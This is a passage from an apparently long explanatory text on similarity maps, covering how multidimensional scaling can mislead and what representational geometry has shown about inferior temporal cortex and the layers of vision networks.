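Correlation distances can violate the triangle inequality, so a map can't always reproduce them exactly. Suppose pattern A correlates at 0.5 with B, B correlates at 0.5 with C, and A correlates at −0.5 with C. The correlation distances are 0.5 from A to B, 0.5 from B to C, and 1.5 from A to C, which is more than the other two combined. Classical MDS gives eigenvalues of about 1.13, 0 and −0.21. A map that keeps only the positive eigenvalue places A and C the correct 1.5 apart, but it puts B halfway between them, 0.75 from each instead of 0.5.

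Taking square roots first fixes this, because 1 minus a correlation is proportional to a squared Euclidean distance between standardised patterns. The three points then fit exactly, as a wide triangle. Torgerson worked with human judgements that left the zero point of the distance scale undetermined, so his procedure estimated a constant to add to every distance. Adding 0.5 to each of the three original distances here also gives a perfect fit, but puts the points in a straight line. The map's shape therefore depends on what the experimenter assumes about the scale of the dissimilarities.

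Groenen and Borg note that real data almost never form an exact table of Euclidean distances, and the usual practice is to keep the largest positive eigenvalues and drop the rest. Small negative eigenvalues are usually harmless, and cross-validated distances will probably produce some because they can themselves be negative. A negative eigenvalue nearly as large in magnitude as the leading positive ones means that the map misrepresents the table.

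### Four images, all equally far apart

Even when the distances are Euclidean, two dimensions may be too few to reproduce them. Suppose a network has four units, and a cat, a hammer, a tulip and a bus each activate a different one at strength 1. Every pair of patterns then has a squared distance of 2, and B has eigenvalues of 1, 1, 1 and 0. The images lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. A flat map keeps two of the three equal eigenvalues, and therefore two thirds of the variance.

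Four points on a flat surface cannot all be the same distance apart, so the map has to show differences that are not in the data. One solution is a square with sides of 1 and diagonals of 1.41. If the cat and the bus happen to be at opposite corners, a reader might conclude that the cat is more like the hammer than like the bus. Another solution puts three images in a triangle and the fourth in the middle, 0.82 from each of the others, which makes the fourth look like the typical object of the set. Both solutions keep exactly two thirds of the variance. Because the eigenvalues are equal, classical MDS has no criterion for choosing between them, and the result depends on incidental details of the software.

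The problem gets worse with more images. If 92 images are all equally far apart, there are 91 equal eigenvalues, and a two-dimensional map keeps 2/91 of the variance, or about 2 per cent. Images are nearly equally far apart when a large number of units respond to them at random. For methods that fit map distances directly, Groenen and Borg report a proof that equal dissimilarities give evenly spaced points on a line in one dimension and concentric circles in two. A round map with some images in the centre and others around the rim may therefore contain no information about which images are alike.

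### Fitting sizes or only their order

Classical MDS builds its map from dot products. When the original distances are Euclidean, the flat map is a projection, like a shadow, so it can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Meulman, in *Nonmetric Multidimensional Scaling*, describes this as a general property of the method, but the example of A, B and C shows that the map can lengthen non-Euclidean dissimilarities.

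The alternative is to adjust the points until the map distances themselves fit as well as possible. Roger Shepard, later one of the two authors of the argument for second-order isomorphism, developed this approach at Bell Laboratories. Shepard (1962), in *The analysis of proximities*, required only that map distances rise and fall in the same order as the dissimilarities. His procedure had no explicit measure of error, and his colleague Joseph Kruskal supplied one. Kruskal (1964), in *Multidimensional Scaling by Optimizing Goodness of Fit to a Nonmetric Hypothesis*, defined the best map as the one that minimises a quantity now called stress:

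stress = √[ Σ(d̂ᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σdᵢⱼ² ]

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j on the map, d̂ᵢⱼ is the target for that distance, and the sums run over all pairs. In metric MDS, the targets are the dissimilarities multiplied by a constant, sometimes with another constant added. In non-metric MDS, they can be any numbers that never decrease as the dissimilarities increase.

Non-metric scaling finds its target distances by monotone regression. Suppose three pairs of images, listed from least to most dissimilar, are 2, 4 and 3 apart on the current map. The last two distances are in the wrong order, so the procedure replaces both with their average, giving targets of 2, 3.5 and 3.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared map distances to 29, so the stress is √(0.5/29), or about 0.13. The program then moves the points so that the distance of 4 shrinks and the distance of 3 grows,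 computes new targets, and repeats until the stress stops falling.

The order of the distances alone can determine a map well. A flat map of thirty images has 60 coordinates but 435 distances to put in order, which leaves little freedom to move the points. Using only the order also suits fMRI, for the same reason that rank correlation does.

Non-metric MDS can make categories look more tightly clustered than they are. In the first toy system, both within-category distances are smaller than all four between-category distances. A map that puts the dog exactly on top of the cat, and the car exactly on top of the truck, never reverses the order of two dissimilarities, so its stress is zero. The same would be true of 46 animals and 46 artefacts if every within-category distance were smaller than every between-category one, however varied the animals were. Groenen and Borg observe that metric solutions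 often have fewer tight clusters of points. Researchers who claim that a network sorts images into sharply separate categories should therefore check that the clusters also appear in a metric map.

Ties can also hide a poor fit. Some versions of monotone regression let equal dissimilarities have unequal targets, so every arrangement of the four equidistant images has zero stress, including the square and the triangle. Metric MDS gives the square a stress of about 0.17 and the triangle about 0.26, which shows that neither fits perfectly and that the square fits better.

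Low stress partly reflects how freely the method can transform the dissimilarities. Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw (2022), in *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R*, fitted correlations between eight items of an intelligence test in several ways. Stress was 0.227 when the target distances had to be proportional to the dissimilarities, 0.080 when a constant could be added, and 0.015 when the target distances only had to preserve the order of the dissimilarities.

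The iterative methods can also stop at a map that no small movement of the points would improve, even though a better map exists. Researchers usually guard against this by starting from many random arrangements. With similarity ratings for 12 countries, the best of Mair and colleagues' 100 random starts gave a stress of 0.2178, compared with 0.2185 when they started from the classical solution. Maps with such similar stress can be quite different, and Mair and colleagues endorse choosing whichever map with acceptable stress is easiest to interpret. That is risky when the map is meant as evidence for a feature, because the easiest map to interpret may be the one that matches what the researcher already believed.

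### What do the axes and clusters mean?

Rotating or reflecting a map leaves all its distances unchanged, so "left to right" has no meaning of its own. Classical MDS makes the direction of greatest spread the first axis, but a network could encode two features in directions that are both at an angle to that axis. Kruskal and most early users tried to interpret a map's dimensions. Louis Guttman, who developed a rival method in the 1960s, used the axes only to place the points and looked for any pattern that matched knowledge about the items, including regions, neighbourhoods and circles. The Morse code map supports his view, since its two regularities run in directions that are not at right angles.

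A researcher can use regression to test whether a direction on the map corresponds to a property. The regression predicts each image's value on the property from its coordinates, and the fitted weights give the direction in which the property increases. Mair and colleagues did this for a two-dimensional map of 60 mental states, such as awe and fatigue, based on dissimilarities between fMRI responses. Position on the map explained 44 per cent of the variance in ratings of emotion, 36 per cent for reason, and only 9 per cent for mind. Axis labels alone would not have shown these differences. A weak fit may mean that the property lies in a dimension the map left out. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, argue that the axes of MDS and PCA are often hard to interpret beyond the first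 few, and propose a non-negative factorization instead.

The choice of images affects both the axes and the clusters. Suppose a population's response varies smoothly with an animal's size. If the experimenter shows only mice, hamsters, rhinos and elephants, the map will have two clusters, and adding dogs, sheep and cows will fill the gap between them. The clusters in the first map reflect real differences between those images, but they aren't evidence that the population divides animals into two kinds.

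The mix of images can also affect which feature gets the first axis, even if the network stays the same. If living things and artefacts differ by 2 in their response patterns, the difference contributes 4p(1 − p) to the variance per image, where p is the proportion of living things. This contribution is 1 when half the images show living things and 0.36 when one in ten does. An independent feature that contributes 0.5 in both sets would get the second axis in the balanced set and the first axis in the unbalanced one.

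Many published maps of network responses use t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008. It converts the distances between images into probabilities of being neighbours, which fall quickly with distance, and arranges the points so that the probabilities on the map are close to the original ones. It heavily penalises separating close neighbours but barely penalises misplacing distant images. The map is therefore good at showing which images have similar patterns, but cluster sizes and the gaps between clusters do not reliably reflect the original distances. The user also chooses roughly how many neighbours to consider for each image, and different settings can give different clusters. Metric MDS is safer for questions about the overall geometry.

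### A gradient that looks like a horseshoe

When images differ along a single gradient, the map often shows an arch instead of a line, which can look like evidence of a second feature. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, explain why using points evenly spaced along a line from 0 to 1. Given the exact distances, classical MDS recovers the line. They then replace each distance d with 1 − e^(−d), which is almost the same for close points but levels off for distant ones, so the table contains good information only about neighbours.

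They double-centre these values and find that the two leading eigenvectors are close to sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½)), where x is the position on the line. Their eigenvalues are about 0.07 and 0.02. From one end of the line to the other, the sine mostly rises, while the cosine rises from −1 to 1 and falls back to −1. Plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe, even though the second axis adds no information beyond x.

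Units with narrow tuning can produce the same effect. Imagine six units, each tuned to a different band of sizes, and pictures of a mouse, a cat, a sheep, a horse and an elephant. The mouse activates the first and second units at strength 1, the cat the second and third, and so on. Neighbours in size share one unit, so their squared distance is 2. All other pairs share none, and their squared distance is 4, whether the pair is mouse and sheep or mouse and elephant. Classical MDS gives these coordinates:

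| Image | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| mouse | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| cat | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| sheep | 0 | −1.02 |
| horse | −0.87 | −0.20 |
| elephant | −0.87 | 0.71 |

The points form a U. The units encode only size, but a researcher could easily mistake the second axis for another feature, such as "ordinary size", with the sheep at one end and the mouse and elephant at the other. The map also puts the mouse closer to the elephant (1.73) than to the sheep (1.93), although both distances are actually 2. The curve itself is real, because the patterns follow a curved path through the six-dimensional space, but the number of axes need not match the number of features.

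A horseshoe can still be informative, since the images appear along the curve in the same order as along the gradient, though the map doesn't show which end comes first. Diaconis and colleagues used MDS to map the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. Their three-dimensional map had two horseshoes, one for each party, and the order along the curves mostly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal each member was. The one clear exception among the Republicans was the pair Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht, who were far apart in the MDS order, at ranks 248 and 373. Each had taken the liberal position on three of the 20 votes behind one rating, but never on the same vote. Two images could likewise have the same value on a named feature and still evoke quite different patterns.

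### Checking a map

Stress falls as the number of dimensions rises, so researchers usually plot stress against the number of dimensions and look for the point where adding more barely reduces it. For the four equidistant images, metric stress drops from 0.17 in two dimensions to zero in three, because four equidistant points form a tetrahedron. The drop is rarely so clean with real data. Kruskal suggested that a stress of 0.20 is poor, 0.10 fair and 0.05 good, but Mair and colleagues warn against applying this scale mechanically, because stress tends to rise with the number of items.

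Shuffling gives a better benchmark. Mair and colleagues mapped nine measures of managers' performance with a stress of 0.241, and shuffled versions of the same dissimilarities often fit as well (p = 0.294). Their map of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress, reported by survivors of a 2008 earthquake, had a stress of 0.184. That is also unimpressive on Kruskal's scale, but shuffling the survivors' answers almost never gave a fit that good (p < 0.001). Passing this test doesn't show much, since most real data have some structure.

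A single stress value cannot show which distances are wrong. A Shepard diagram plots each pair's map distance against its original dissimilarity, and the points for a faithful map form a narrow band. The square map of the equidistant images would put points at two heights above the same original dissimilarity, showing that the differences in map distance are false. For the toy animals and vehicles, the points for the large distances would lie almost exactly on the line for a perfect map, and the dog-cat point would be well below it. It also makes sense to check any striking pair or cluster in the RDM before basing an argument on it.

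Extra dimensions can fit noise, so a stricter test is to hide some entries of the table, fit the map to the rest, and measure how well the map predicts the hidden ones. The entries are not independent, so the experimenter must choose carefully which ones to hide. Mahner and colleagues developed such a procedure for their factorization and tested it on simulated data with a known number of dimensions. It found the right number more accurately than looking for a bend in the eigenvalues or comparing them with those of random data. On real data sets from behaviour, brains and an artificial network, the number it chose ranged from 2 to 268. Their factorization is a different model from MDS, but the upper end of that range suggests how much a flat map can leave out.

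Finally, the experimenter can check whether the map stays the same when the data change slightly. They can drop each image in turn, or resample the units with replacement and recompute the RDM, then rotate and reflect the resulting maps into alignment. The map can seem more stable under one method than the other. In a map of 16 symptoms of depression, Mair and colleagues found almost no movement when they left out one symptom at a time, with a stability score of 0.998 out of 1. When they resampled the patients' data instead, the score was 0.963 and the position of one symptom, difficulty falling asleep, was fairly uncertain. For a vision network, dropping one photograph out of 92 will rarely move the others much, so dropping a whole group, such as all the faces, is a more informative way to test whether the axis that seemed to represent animacy is still there.

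## What have similarity maps shown about neurons in visual cortex?

Most of this research concerns inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last mainly visual stage of the pathway primates use to recognise objects. A single neuron's response there gives little information about which picture the animal is seeing. Rolls and Tovee (1995) tested neurons in monkey temporal cortex with 68 stimuli and scored each neuron on an index that equals 1 if the neuron fires equally to all the stimuli and 1/68 if it fires to only one. The average was 0.65. Because information about a stimulus is spread over many neurons, they also used multidimensional scaling (MDS) to map the stimuli from the responses of the whole group.

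*Sparse population coding of faces in the inferotemporal cortex* (Young and Yamane, 1992) analysed populations of cells that respond to faces. Population responses in anterior inferotemporal cortex reflected the faces' physical properties, while those in the superior temporal polysensory area reflected other aspects, such as how familiar the faces were. This was early evidence that two populations can arrange the same kind of stimulus differently. But nobody knows the correct arrangement of a set of real faces, so it is hard to tell how faithful a similarity map of them is.

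### Shapes with known parameters

Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2001), in *Inferotemporal neurons represent low-dimensional configurations of parameterized shapes*, avoided this problem by generating their own stimuli, each a closed outline made by adding seven waves of different frequencies around a contour. They made three groups of eight shapes and varied only the strengths of two waves within each group. When plotted by those two strengths, each group's eight shapes form a square, with one at each corner and one along each side. This is the strongest kind of test of a similarity map because the experimenters know the true configuration, including its number of dimensions, before recording from any neurons.

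Researchers recorded from 124 inferotemporal neurons in two monkeys, computed Euclidean distances between the response patterns, and ran non-metric multidimensional scaling separately on three groups of eight shapes. Two dimensions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance in every group. Such a close fit is partly expected, because a flat map of eight points has 16 coordinates to fit only 28 distances. The order of the shapes is better evidence. There are 2,520 ways to arrange eight items in a ring, and the neural map recovered the right one in two groups. In the third, the rank correlation with the right order was 0.98, which is what swapping two neighbours would give.

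The maps also preserved some of the square arrangement. In a square, lines from a shape to its two neighbours meet at 90 degrees if the shape is at a corner and 180 degrees if it is along a side. If the eight shapes were evenly spaced on a circle, every angle would be 135 degrees. On the neural maps, the angles were reliably larger for side shapes than for corner shapes.

The recovered maps were imperfect squares. Op de Beeck and colleagues compared them with distances computed from the shapes' pixels, which also form a rough square. In the first group, one shape lay closer to the centre than the pixels predicted. In the second, the neurons separated the shapes on the right of the square more than those on the left. In the third, the neurons were more sensitive to one of the two parameters than the other.

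These departures were probably not noise, because two other monkeys showed the same three distortions in their errors when judging whether pairs of the shapes were the same or different. The neural distances predicted the monkeys' performance better than the pixel distances did. Two human observers' similarity ratings also showed the distortion in the third group. The maps therefore seem to have accurately reflected the neurons' responses, which stretched some physical differences between the shapes and compressed others.

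Even so, recovering the two parameters doesn't show that the neurons encode them. Op de Beeck and colleagues note that the macaque visual system does not directly code the waves they used to build the shapes. Units tuned to the sum and the difference of the two strengths would also give a perfect square, since rotating the response patterns leaves the distances between them unchanged. Many populations whose responses change gradually with shape would give a similar result over a small enough range of shapes.

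The individual neurons behaved rather like the modules in Edelman's theory. Within a group of shapes, a neuron's response usually fell steadily as the shapes became less like its preferred one. Across groups, though, many neurons responded about equally to shapes that looked quite different. The three groups still formed separate clusters in the population's responses, which would have been easy to miss by studying one neuron at a time. For shapes within a group, samples of only eight neurons were enough on average for a significant match with the pixel distances.

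### A thousand photographs

Natural photographs have no known configuration to recover, so the experimenter has to look for structure in the data. Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007), in *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*, recorded from 674 neurons in the anterior IT cortex of two monkeys, using 1,084 colour pictures of isolated objects. The monkeys only had to look at a central spot while each picture appeared for 105 milliseconds. Tanaka (2017) explains in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* that the team tested only one or two cells at a time, over several months. The "population" is therefore a table of responses assembled from two brains. The table is enough to compute an RDM from average responses, but it can't show how the neurons vary together from moment to moment.

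An MDS map based on correlation distance showed four rough clusters of faces, bodies, hands and inanimate objects. Its two dimensions explained only about 35 per cent of the variance, so Kiani and colleagues also used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the two most similar pictures or groups until all the pictures are in one tree. The tree first split into animate and inanimate objects. The animate branch contained 94 per cent of the animate pictures, and 90 per cent of the pictures on it were animate. Further down, the animate branch divided into faces, hands and bodies, and the faces divided into human, monkey and other animal faces.

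The inanimate branch had far less structure. Of the 12 inanimate categories Kiani and colleagues looked for, including furniture, food, flowers and tools, only cars had a matching branch. They suggest this is because such categories matter little to a monkey. Another possibility is that the members of a category like furniture look less alike than human faces do.

Before computing the correlations, they subtracted each neuron's mean response over the pictures, which can create misleading structure. They report similar results with other normalisations and with Euclidean distance, so the categories do not seem to depend on the subtraction. Their observation that animate and inanimate objects generally evoked negatively correlated patterns is less informative, because the subtraction forces some correlations to be negative.

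Single cells were much less categorical than the population. Only 255 of the 674 responded significantly more to one category, or one combination of categories, than to all the others. Even in those cells, many pictures from outside the preferred category evoked stronger responses than some pictures within it. Averaging 10 to 20 cells with the same preference removed most of this overlap. A simple linear classifier trained on half the pictures assigned 86 per cent of the rest to the right category, compared with 50 per cent when the pictures were grouped at random. A later stage of the brain could therefore read out the categories fairly easily, though these results don't show that it does.

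### The same pictures in monkeys and people

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed 92 of these pictures to four people in an fMRI scanner. They computed a human RDM from the 316 voxels in IT that responded most strongly to objects in separate scans, and compared it with an RDM from the 674 monkey neurons. Both RDMs used correlation distance.

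The two RDMs correlated at 0.49. Maps and cluster trees from both species separated animate from inanimate objects, and faces from bodies. The pictures that the two species arranged least consistently were an aubergine and the back of a human head, which were also the only two the human subjects described as ambiguous.

Shared categories could produce a correlation like this even if the finer arrangement were unrelated, so Kriegeskorte and colleagues repeated the comparison on subsets of the pairs.

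| Pairs of pictures | Correlation between species |
|---|---|
| all pairs | 0.49 |
| both animate | 0.51 |
| both inanimate | 0.20 |
| one animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| both faces, human or animal | 0.31 |
| both human faces | −0.05 |
| both animal faces | 0.12 |

All but the last two were statistically significant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues conclude that IT groups objects into categories and arranges them continuously within each category, and that the two species share both features. The evidence for a shared continuous arrangement is weaker. The correlation among animate objects includes the division between faces and bodies. The correlation among faces may come mostly from the difference between human and animal faces. It disappears when each kind is analysed alone, although those subsets have only 66 pairs each. The correlation of 0.20 among inanimate objects is better evidence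 of a shared arrangement that does not depend on the main categories, but it is small.

The human scans also covered early visual cortex, which receives visual signals before IT does. Kriegeskorte and colleagues ranked all the dissimilarities within each region from 0 to 100 and measured how much higher the average was for pairs that crossed the animate-inanimate boundary. The difference was 36 points in IT and between 2 and 7 in early visual cortex, depending on how many voxels they included. The two regions' RDMs still correlated at 0.38, partly because pictures that evoked similar patterns in early visual cortex tended to do so in IT as well. IT seems to add a category division to an arrangement that still partly reflects the pictures' appearance.

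Representational geometry can change from one visual area to the next even when the earlier area already carries the information. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe an fMRI study of colour in which a classifier could identify colours most accurately from primary visual cortex (V1), but the distances between colours matched human perception only in V4, a later area. For objects, *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) found that people tend to judge two objects as similar when they evoke similar patterns of activity in human inferior temporal cortex (IT). IT predicted these judgements better than early visual cortex did.

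### Category or appearance?

Faces are round and have two eyes, and most animal bodies have curved outlines and limbs. A population of neurons that encoded only these visual features could produce the same clusters without encoding animacy.

Both studies tried to rule out simpler explanations. Kiani and colleagues clustered the pictures by their pixels and by the responses of a model of V1, and neither reproduced the categories. They then simulated 674 units in a model of the later visual system, each tuned to a randomly chosen picture from the set, and again found no meaningful groups. Kriegeskorte and colleagues obtained similar results with other models of low and intermediate complexity. These controls make it unlikely that overall colour or brightness explains the categories. But each control rules out only the features in the model it used, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues acknowledge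 that there are infinitely many models to test. Later researchers tried deep networks trained to classify objects, which learn much richer visual features.

Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues (2013) reached a different conclusion in *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership, Accounts for the Structure*, using recordings from 94 neurons in the anterior IT cortex of two monkeys. Most of their 213 greyscale pictures showed 94 kinds of object, with two examples of each. When they clustered the response patterns, the first split partly followed how much of the frame the object covered. Pictures with above-median area made up more than 60 per cent of one branch and about 20 per cent of the other. The split did not separate animals from artefacts, as about 40 per cent of the pictures in each branch were animate. Faces grouped together, but inside a larger cluster of round things that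 included a cup, a ball and a sea urchin.

They then compared the neural clusters with categories based on meaning, on shape features from a model of object recognition, and on simple properties such as brightness and area. Shape or simple visual properties accounted for most of the clusters. Meaning was needed to explain only a few, such as four-limbed animals and birds.

The choice of pictures may partly explain the disagreement. The proportion of animals was similar in both sets, with animate categories making up 449 of the 1,084 pictures (41 per cent) used by Kiani and colleagues. However, 172 of those 449 were faces or hands, which evoke distinctive responses in IT. The set used by Baldassi and colleagues had five human faces and only two pictures of most other kinds of animal. Many faces and hands could give the animate side a strong common structure that a set with more fish, insects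 and crustaceans would lack. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the fish in Kiani and colleagues' study also fell on the animate side of the tree. Baldassi and colleagues also recorded fewer neurons, from a smaller part of IT, and another sample of cells might have given a different first split.

Controlled shapes allow a cleaner test because the experimenter can change an object's category without changing its appearance. During their recordings, Op de Beeck and colleagues trained the monkeys to sort the shapes into two classes. Some rules divided a square of shapes down the middle, while others assigned neighbouring shapes to different classes arbitrarily. Learning the arbitrary rules did not systematically change the number of dimensions, the order of the shapes or the distances between them. No neuron came to respond more strongly to all the shapes in one class than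 to those in the other. This suggests that learning to use a category is not enough to rearrange the geometry of IT responses, at least within weeks. However, monkeys have a lifetime of experience with faces and animals, and evolution may also have shaped their responses to them.

Labels and visual features are harder to separate in photographs. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016, *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*) asked people to describe 96 object pictures using both labels and visual features. They built one model RDM from nested labels such as "human", "mammal" and "animal", and another from features, including parts such as "eye" and "tail". Two such models will make similar predictions, because almost everything with an eye or a tail is an animal. Toosi, Karami and colleagues (2025, *The spatial frequency representation predicts category coding in the inferior temporal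 cortex*) link category coding in IT to spatial frequency, a visual property that describes how fine the detail in an image is and has no obvious connection to meaning.

The two sides may agree more than they appear to. Tanaka, one of Kiani's co-authors, reports that single IT cells respond selectively to moderately complex features that can be defined physically, while categories appear in the pattern across cells. If many cells are tuned to features that animals tend to share, animals will cluster even if no cell encodes animacy. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise propose that evolution and experience have given IT visual features that distinguish categories well. On this view, the animate-inanimate division accurately describes the geometry but isn't a feature the neurons detect. The recordings fit this account better than one in which IT assigns objects to abstract categories regardless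 of their appearance, but they do not identify the features involved.

### What changes when voxels replace neurons?

A voxel's signal reflects the activity of tens of thousands of neurons, so an fMRI map depends on how those neurons are arranged in the tissue as well as on their tuning. In a simple example with four neurons, two prefer animals and two prefer artefacts, and within each pair one prefers round things and the other long things. Each neuron responds with 1 if the category matches its preference, plus 1 if the shape does. The squared distance between the responses to a round animal and a long animal is then 4, the same as between a round animal and a round artefact.

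If one voxel averages the two animal neurons and another averages the two artefact neurons, the round and long animals evoke identical patterns. The squared distance between these patterns drops to 0, while the squared distance between the patterns for the round animal and the round artefact is 2. The neurons encode shape and category equally, but the voxels encode only category because neurons with the same category preference are neighbours. If neurons with the same shape preference were neighbours instead, the voxels would encode only shape.

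The example simplifies how real voxels average their neurons, but it shows why a categorical fMRI map alone is weak evidence about neurons. *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* (2024) similarly argues that fMRI supports strong conclusions about neurons' selectivity only with additional assumptions. The match between species is valuable partly because the monkey neurons formed the same main clusters without averaging into voxels.

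Human IT also contains patches where neurons with similar preferences cluster, such as the fusiform face area and a region that responds to places. The geometry hardly changed when Kriegeskorte and colleagues removed both from the analysis. The category structure was already present with the 100 most responsive voxels and faded only when they included thousands. The human result therefore does not depend on those two regions, though smaller patches of similar neurons could still influence it.

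### Maps at different moments

Newer methods can record far more neurons than Kiani and colleagues could. Noda and colleagues describe an analysis of tens of thousands of neurons across six visual areas in mice that repeatedly watched short films. Individual neurons fired to particular frames, and a t-SNE map of the population responses showed the sequence of the film. However, consecutive frames could be close together on the map because they usually look alike, or because neural activity drifted slowly.

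Timing matters even for still pictures. In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) recorded fMRI from 27 people and electrical activity from the scalp (EEG) from 31 as they viewed 24 photographs. A patterned mask followed each photograph after either 17 or 600 milliseconds. The early mask disrupts recurrent processing, in which signals travel sideways within a visual area or back from later areas, but leaves the first forward pass of signals through these areas intact.

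People could still do the tasks with the early mask, and classifiers could still identify the photographs from people's brain activity. But a classifier trained under one masking condition did much worse under the other, so the response patterns differed between the two conditions. Xie and colleagues used RSA to compare the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to objects, with successive layers of AlexNet. With recurrent processing intact, the region's geometry shifted from reflecting mainly mid-level features towards reflecting more high-level ones.

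A region can therefore have more than one geometry for the same pictures, depending on when the experimenter measures it. This complicates the comparison between monkeys and people. In the monkey recordings, a new picture appeared every 105 milliseconds, and the spike count for each picture ended 210 milliseconds after it appeared. The fMRI signal is much slower and combines early and late activity. Some of the disagreement between the two RDMs may come from this difference in timing rather than from a difference between the species.

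## What does the geometry reveal inside a vision network?

Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, so they can follow the geometry through all of its layers. They can also train the same network ten times from different initial weights, or on different photographs, and compare the results.

### From layers to a grid

The researcher passes a fixed set of images through the trained network and saves the output of each layer. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so each unit is the output of one filter at one position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers called a token. A common size has 14 by 14 patches with 768 numbers each, which gives 150,528 units per layer.

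The researcher has to decide whether to keep each filter's responses at different positions separate or average them. If they keep them separate, moving a cat from the left of a picture to the right changes most of the units' responses, and the two pictures end up far apart. Averaging puts the two pictures close together, so the same layer can have two quite different RDMs.

Comparing every layer's matrix with every other layer's fills a square grid, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. A bright block means that neighbouring layers arrange the images alike, and a sharp edge marks a layer where the arrangement changes. Within one network, the diagonal is always 1 because it compares each layer with itself. In a grid for two networks, the diagonal may not be bright, so a bright one is evidence that both networks go through similar arrangements in the same order.

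### Stages in the grid

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that flawed measures had led earlier studies to suggest that the middle layers of networks trained from different random starting weights have little in common. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, starting each copy from different random weights. They then tested whether each layer's closest match in another copy was the layer at the same depth. With linear CKA, it was 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression from one layer's units to the other's. Variants of canonical correlation analysis, which finds correlated directions in two sets of units, scored between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent.

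Canonical correlation does badly because it doesn't account for how much the responses vary in each direction, so a direction with almost no variance can count as much as one that separates all the categories. CKA gives more weight to directions with more variance, and these were the ones the ten networks shared. In the second-to-last layer, two networks had about ten such directions in common, the same as the number of categories.

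Kornblith and colleagues also used the grid to diagnose a network that was too deep. When they repeated its layers to make it eight times deeper, more than half of the layers had nearly the same geometry as the last one. The extra layers could have been doing nothing useful, or making changes too small to affect the distances much. To find out, they trained a simple classifier on each layer's output. Accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, which was direct evidence that the extra layers weren't making the categories easier to read out.

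*Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) later confirmed the matching of layers. It repeated the comparison with five ResNet-18 networks, which are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, and found consistent relationships using both CKA and an adjusted version of it.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare layers in ResNets and vision transformers, which classify images about equally well. They trained both on a Google data set of about 300 million images and computed CKA from 10,240 images at a time, correcting for the limited sample. The ResNet similarity grids had distinct blocks for lower and higher layers, while the transformer grids were much more uniform, with high similarity between layers far apart. Between the two architectures, the lower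 half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the ResNet's upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last third did not closely resemble any part of the ResNet.

Both architectures have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but in transformers the input is larger relative to the newly computed part. When Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without the skip connections in one block, the uniform grid broke into two parts, with little similarity between the layers before and after that block. This is good evidence that skip connections produce the uniform grid. Removing them from a middle block also lowered performance by 4 per cent.

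High CKA between layers is weak evidence that the later layers compute little that is new. Suppose one layer separates animals from vehicles by 5 units of response, and the next layer keeps that difference and independently separates light pictures from dark ones by 1 unit. With equal numbers of each kind of picture, the CKA between the two layers is 0.999, even though only the second layer encodes whether a picture is light or dark.

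ResNets and transformers also differ in how much of the image their early layers can use. Some of a transformer's attention heads gather information only from nearby patches and others from the whole image, while a ResNet's early filters cover only a small area. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads in the transformer's first block by how far they reached, and found that similarity to the ResNet's early layers fell steadily as reach increased. They conclude that the global heads learn different features. The measurements support this in that the global heads arrange the images differently, but they don't show what those heads respond to.

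They tested location more directly by comparing each token in the final block with the pixels of every patch in the original image, again using CKA. The transformer's tokens were generally most similar to the patch in the same place, while the ResNet's were much less specific. However, this depended on how the network produced its answer. The standard transformer classifies from a separate token that belongs to no patch. When they trained one that averaged all its tokens instead, as a ResNet does, the match between token and patch became weaker. The difference in geometry therefore came partly from the readout and not just from using attention in place of convolution.

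### Ten networks from ten random starts

The matching test only requires corresponding layers in networks trained from different random seeds to be more alike than other pairs of layers. The networks would pass with a similarity of 0.5 between corresponding layers if all the other pairs scored 0.4, so the near-perfect matching does not show that they learn the same geometry.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how similar corresponding layers are across networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They trained ten copies of a nine-layer network called All-CNN-C on CIFAR-10, showing each copy the training images in the same order. Each copy classified between 84.4 and 85.9 per cent of test images correctly. For each layer, they computed an RDM from 1,000 test images using correlation distance, then squared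 the Pearson correlation between two copies' RDMs to get the proportion of variance they share. The first layers were nearly identical across copies, but by the last layer the shared variance had dropped to 44 per cent, a correlation of about 0.67.

They also used multidimensional scaling to map all 90 RDMs, treating each as a single item. The ten networks started close together on the map and spread apart with depth. In the later layers, an RDM often resembled the one from a neighbouring layer of the same network more than the one from the same layer of another network.

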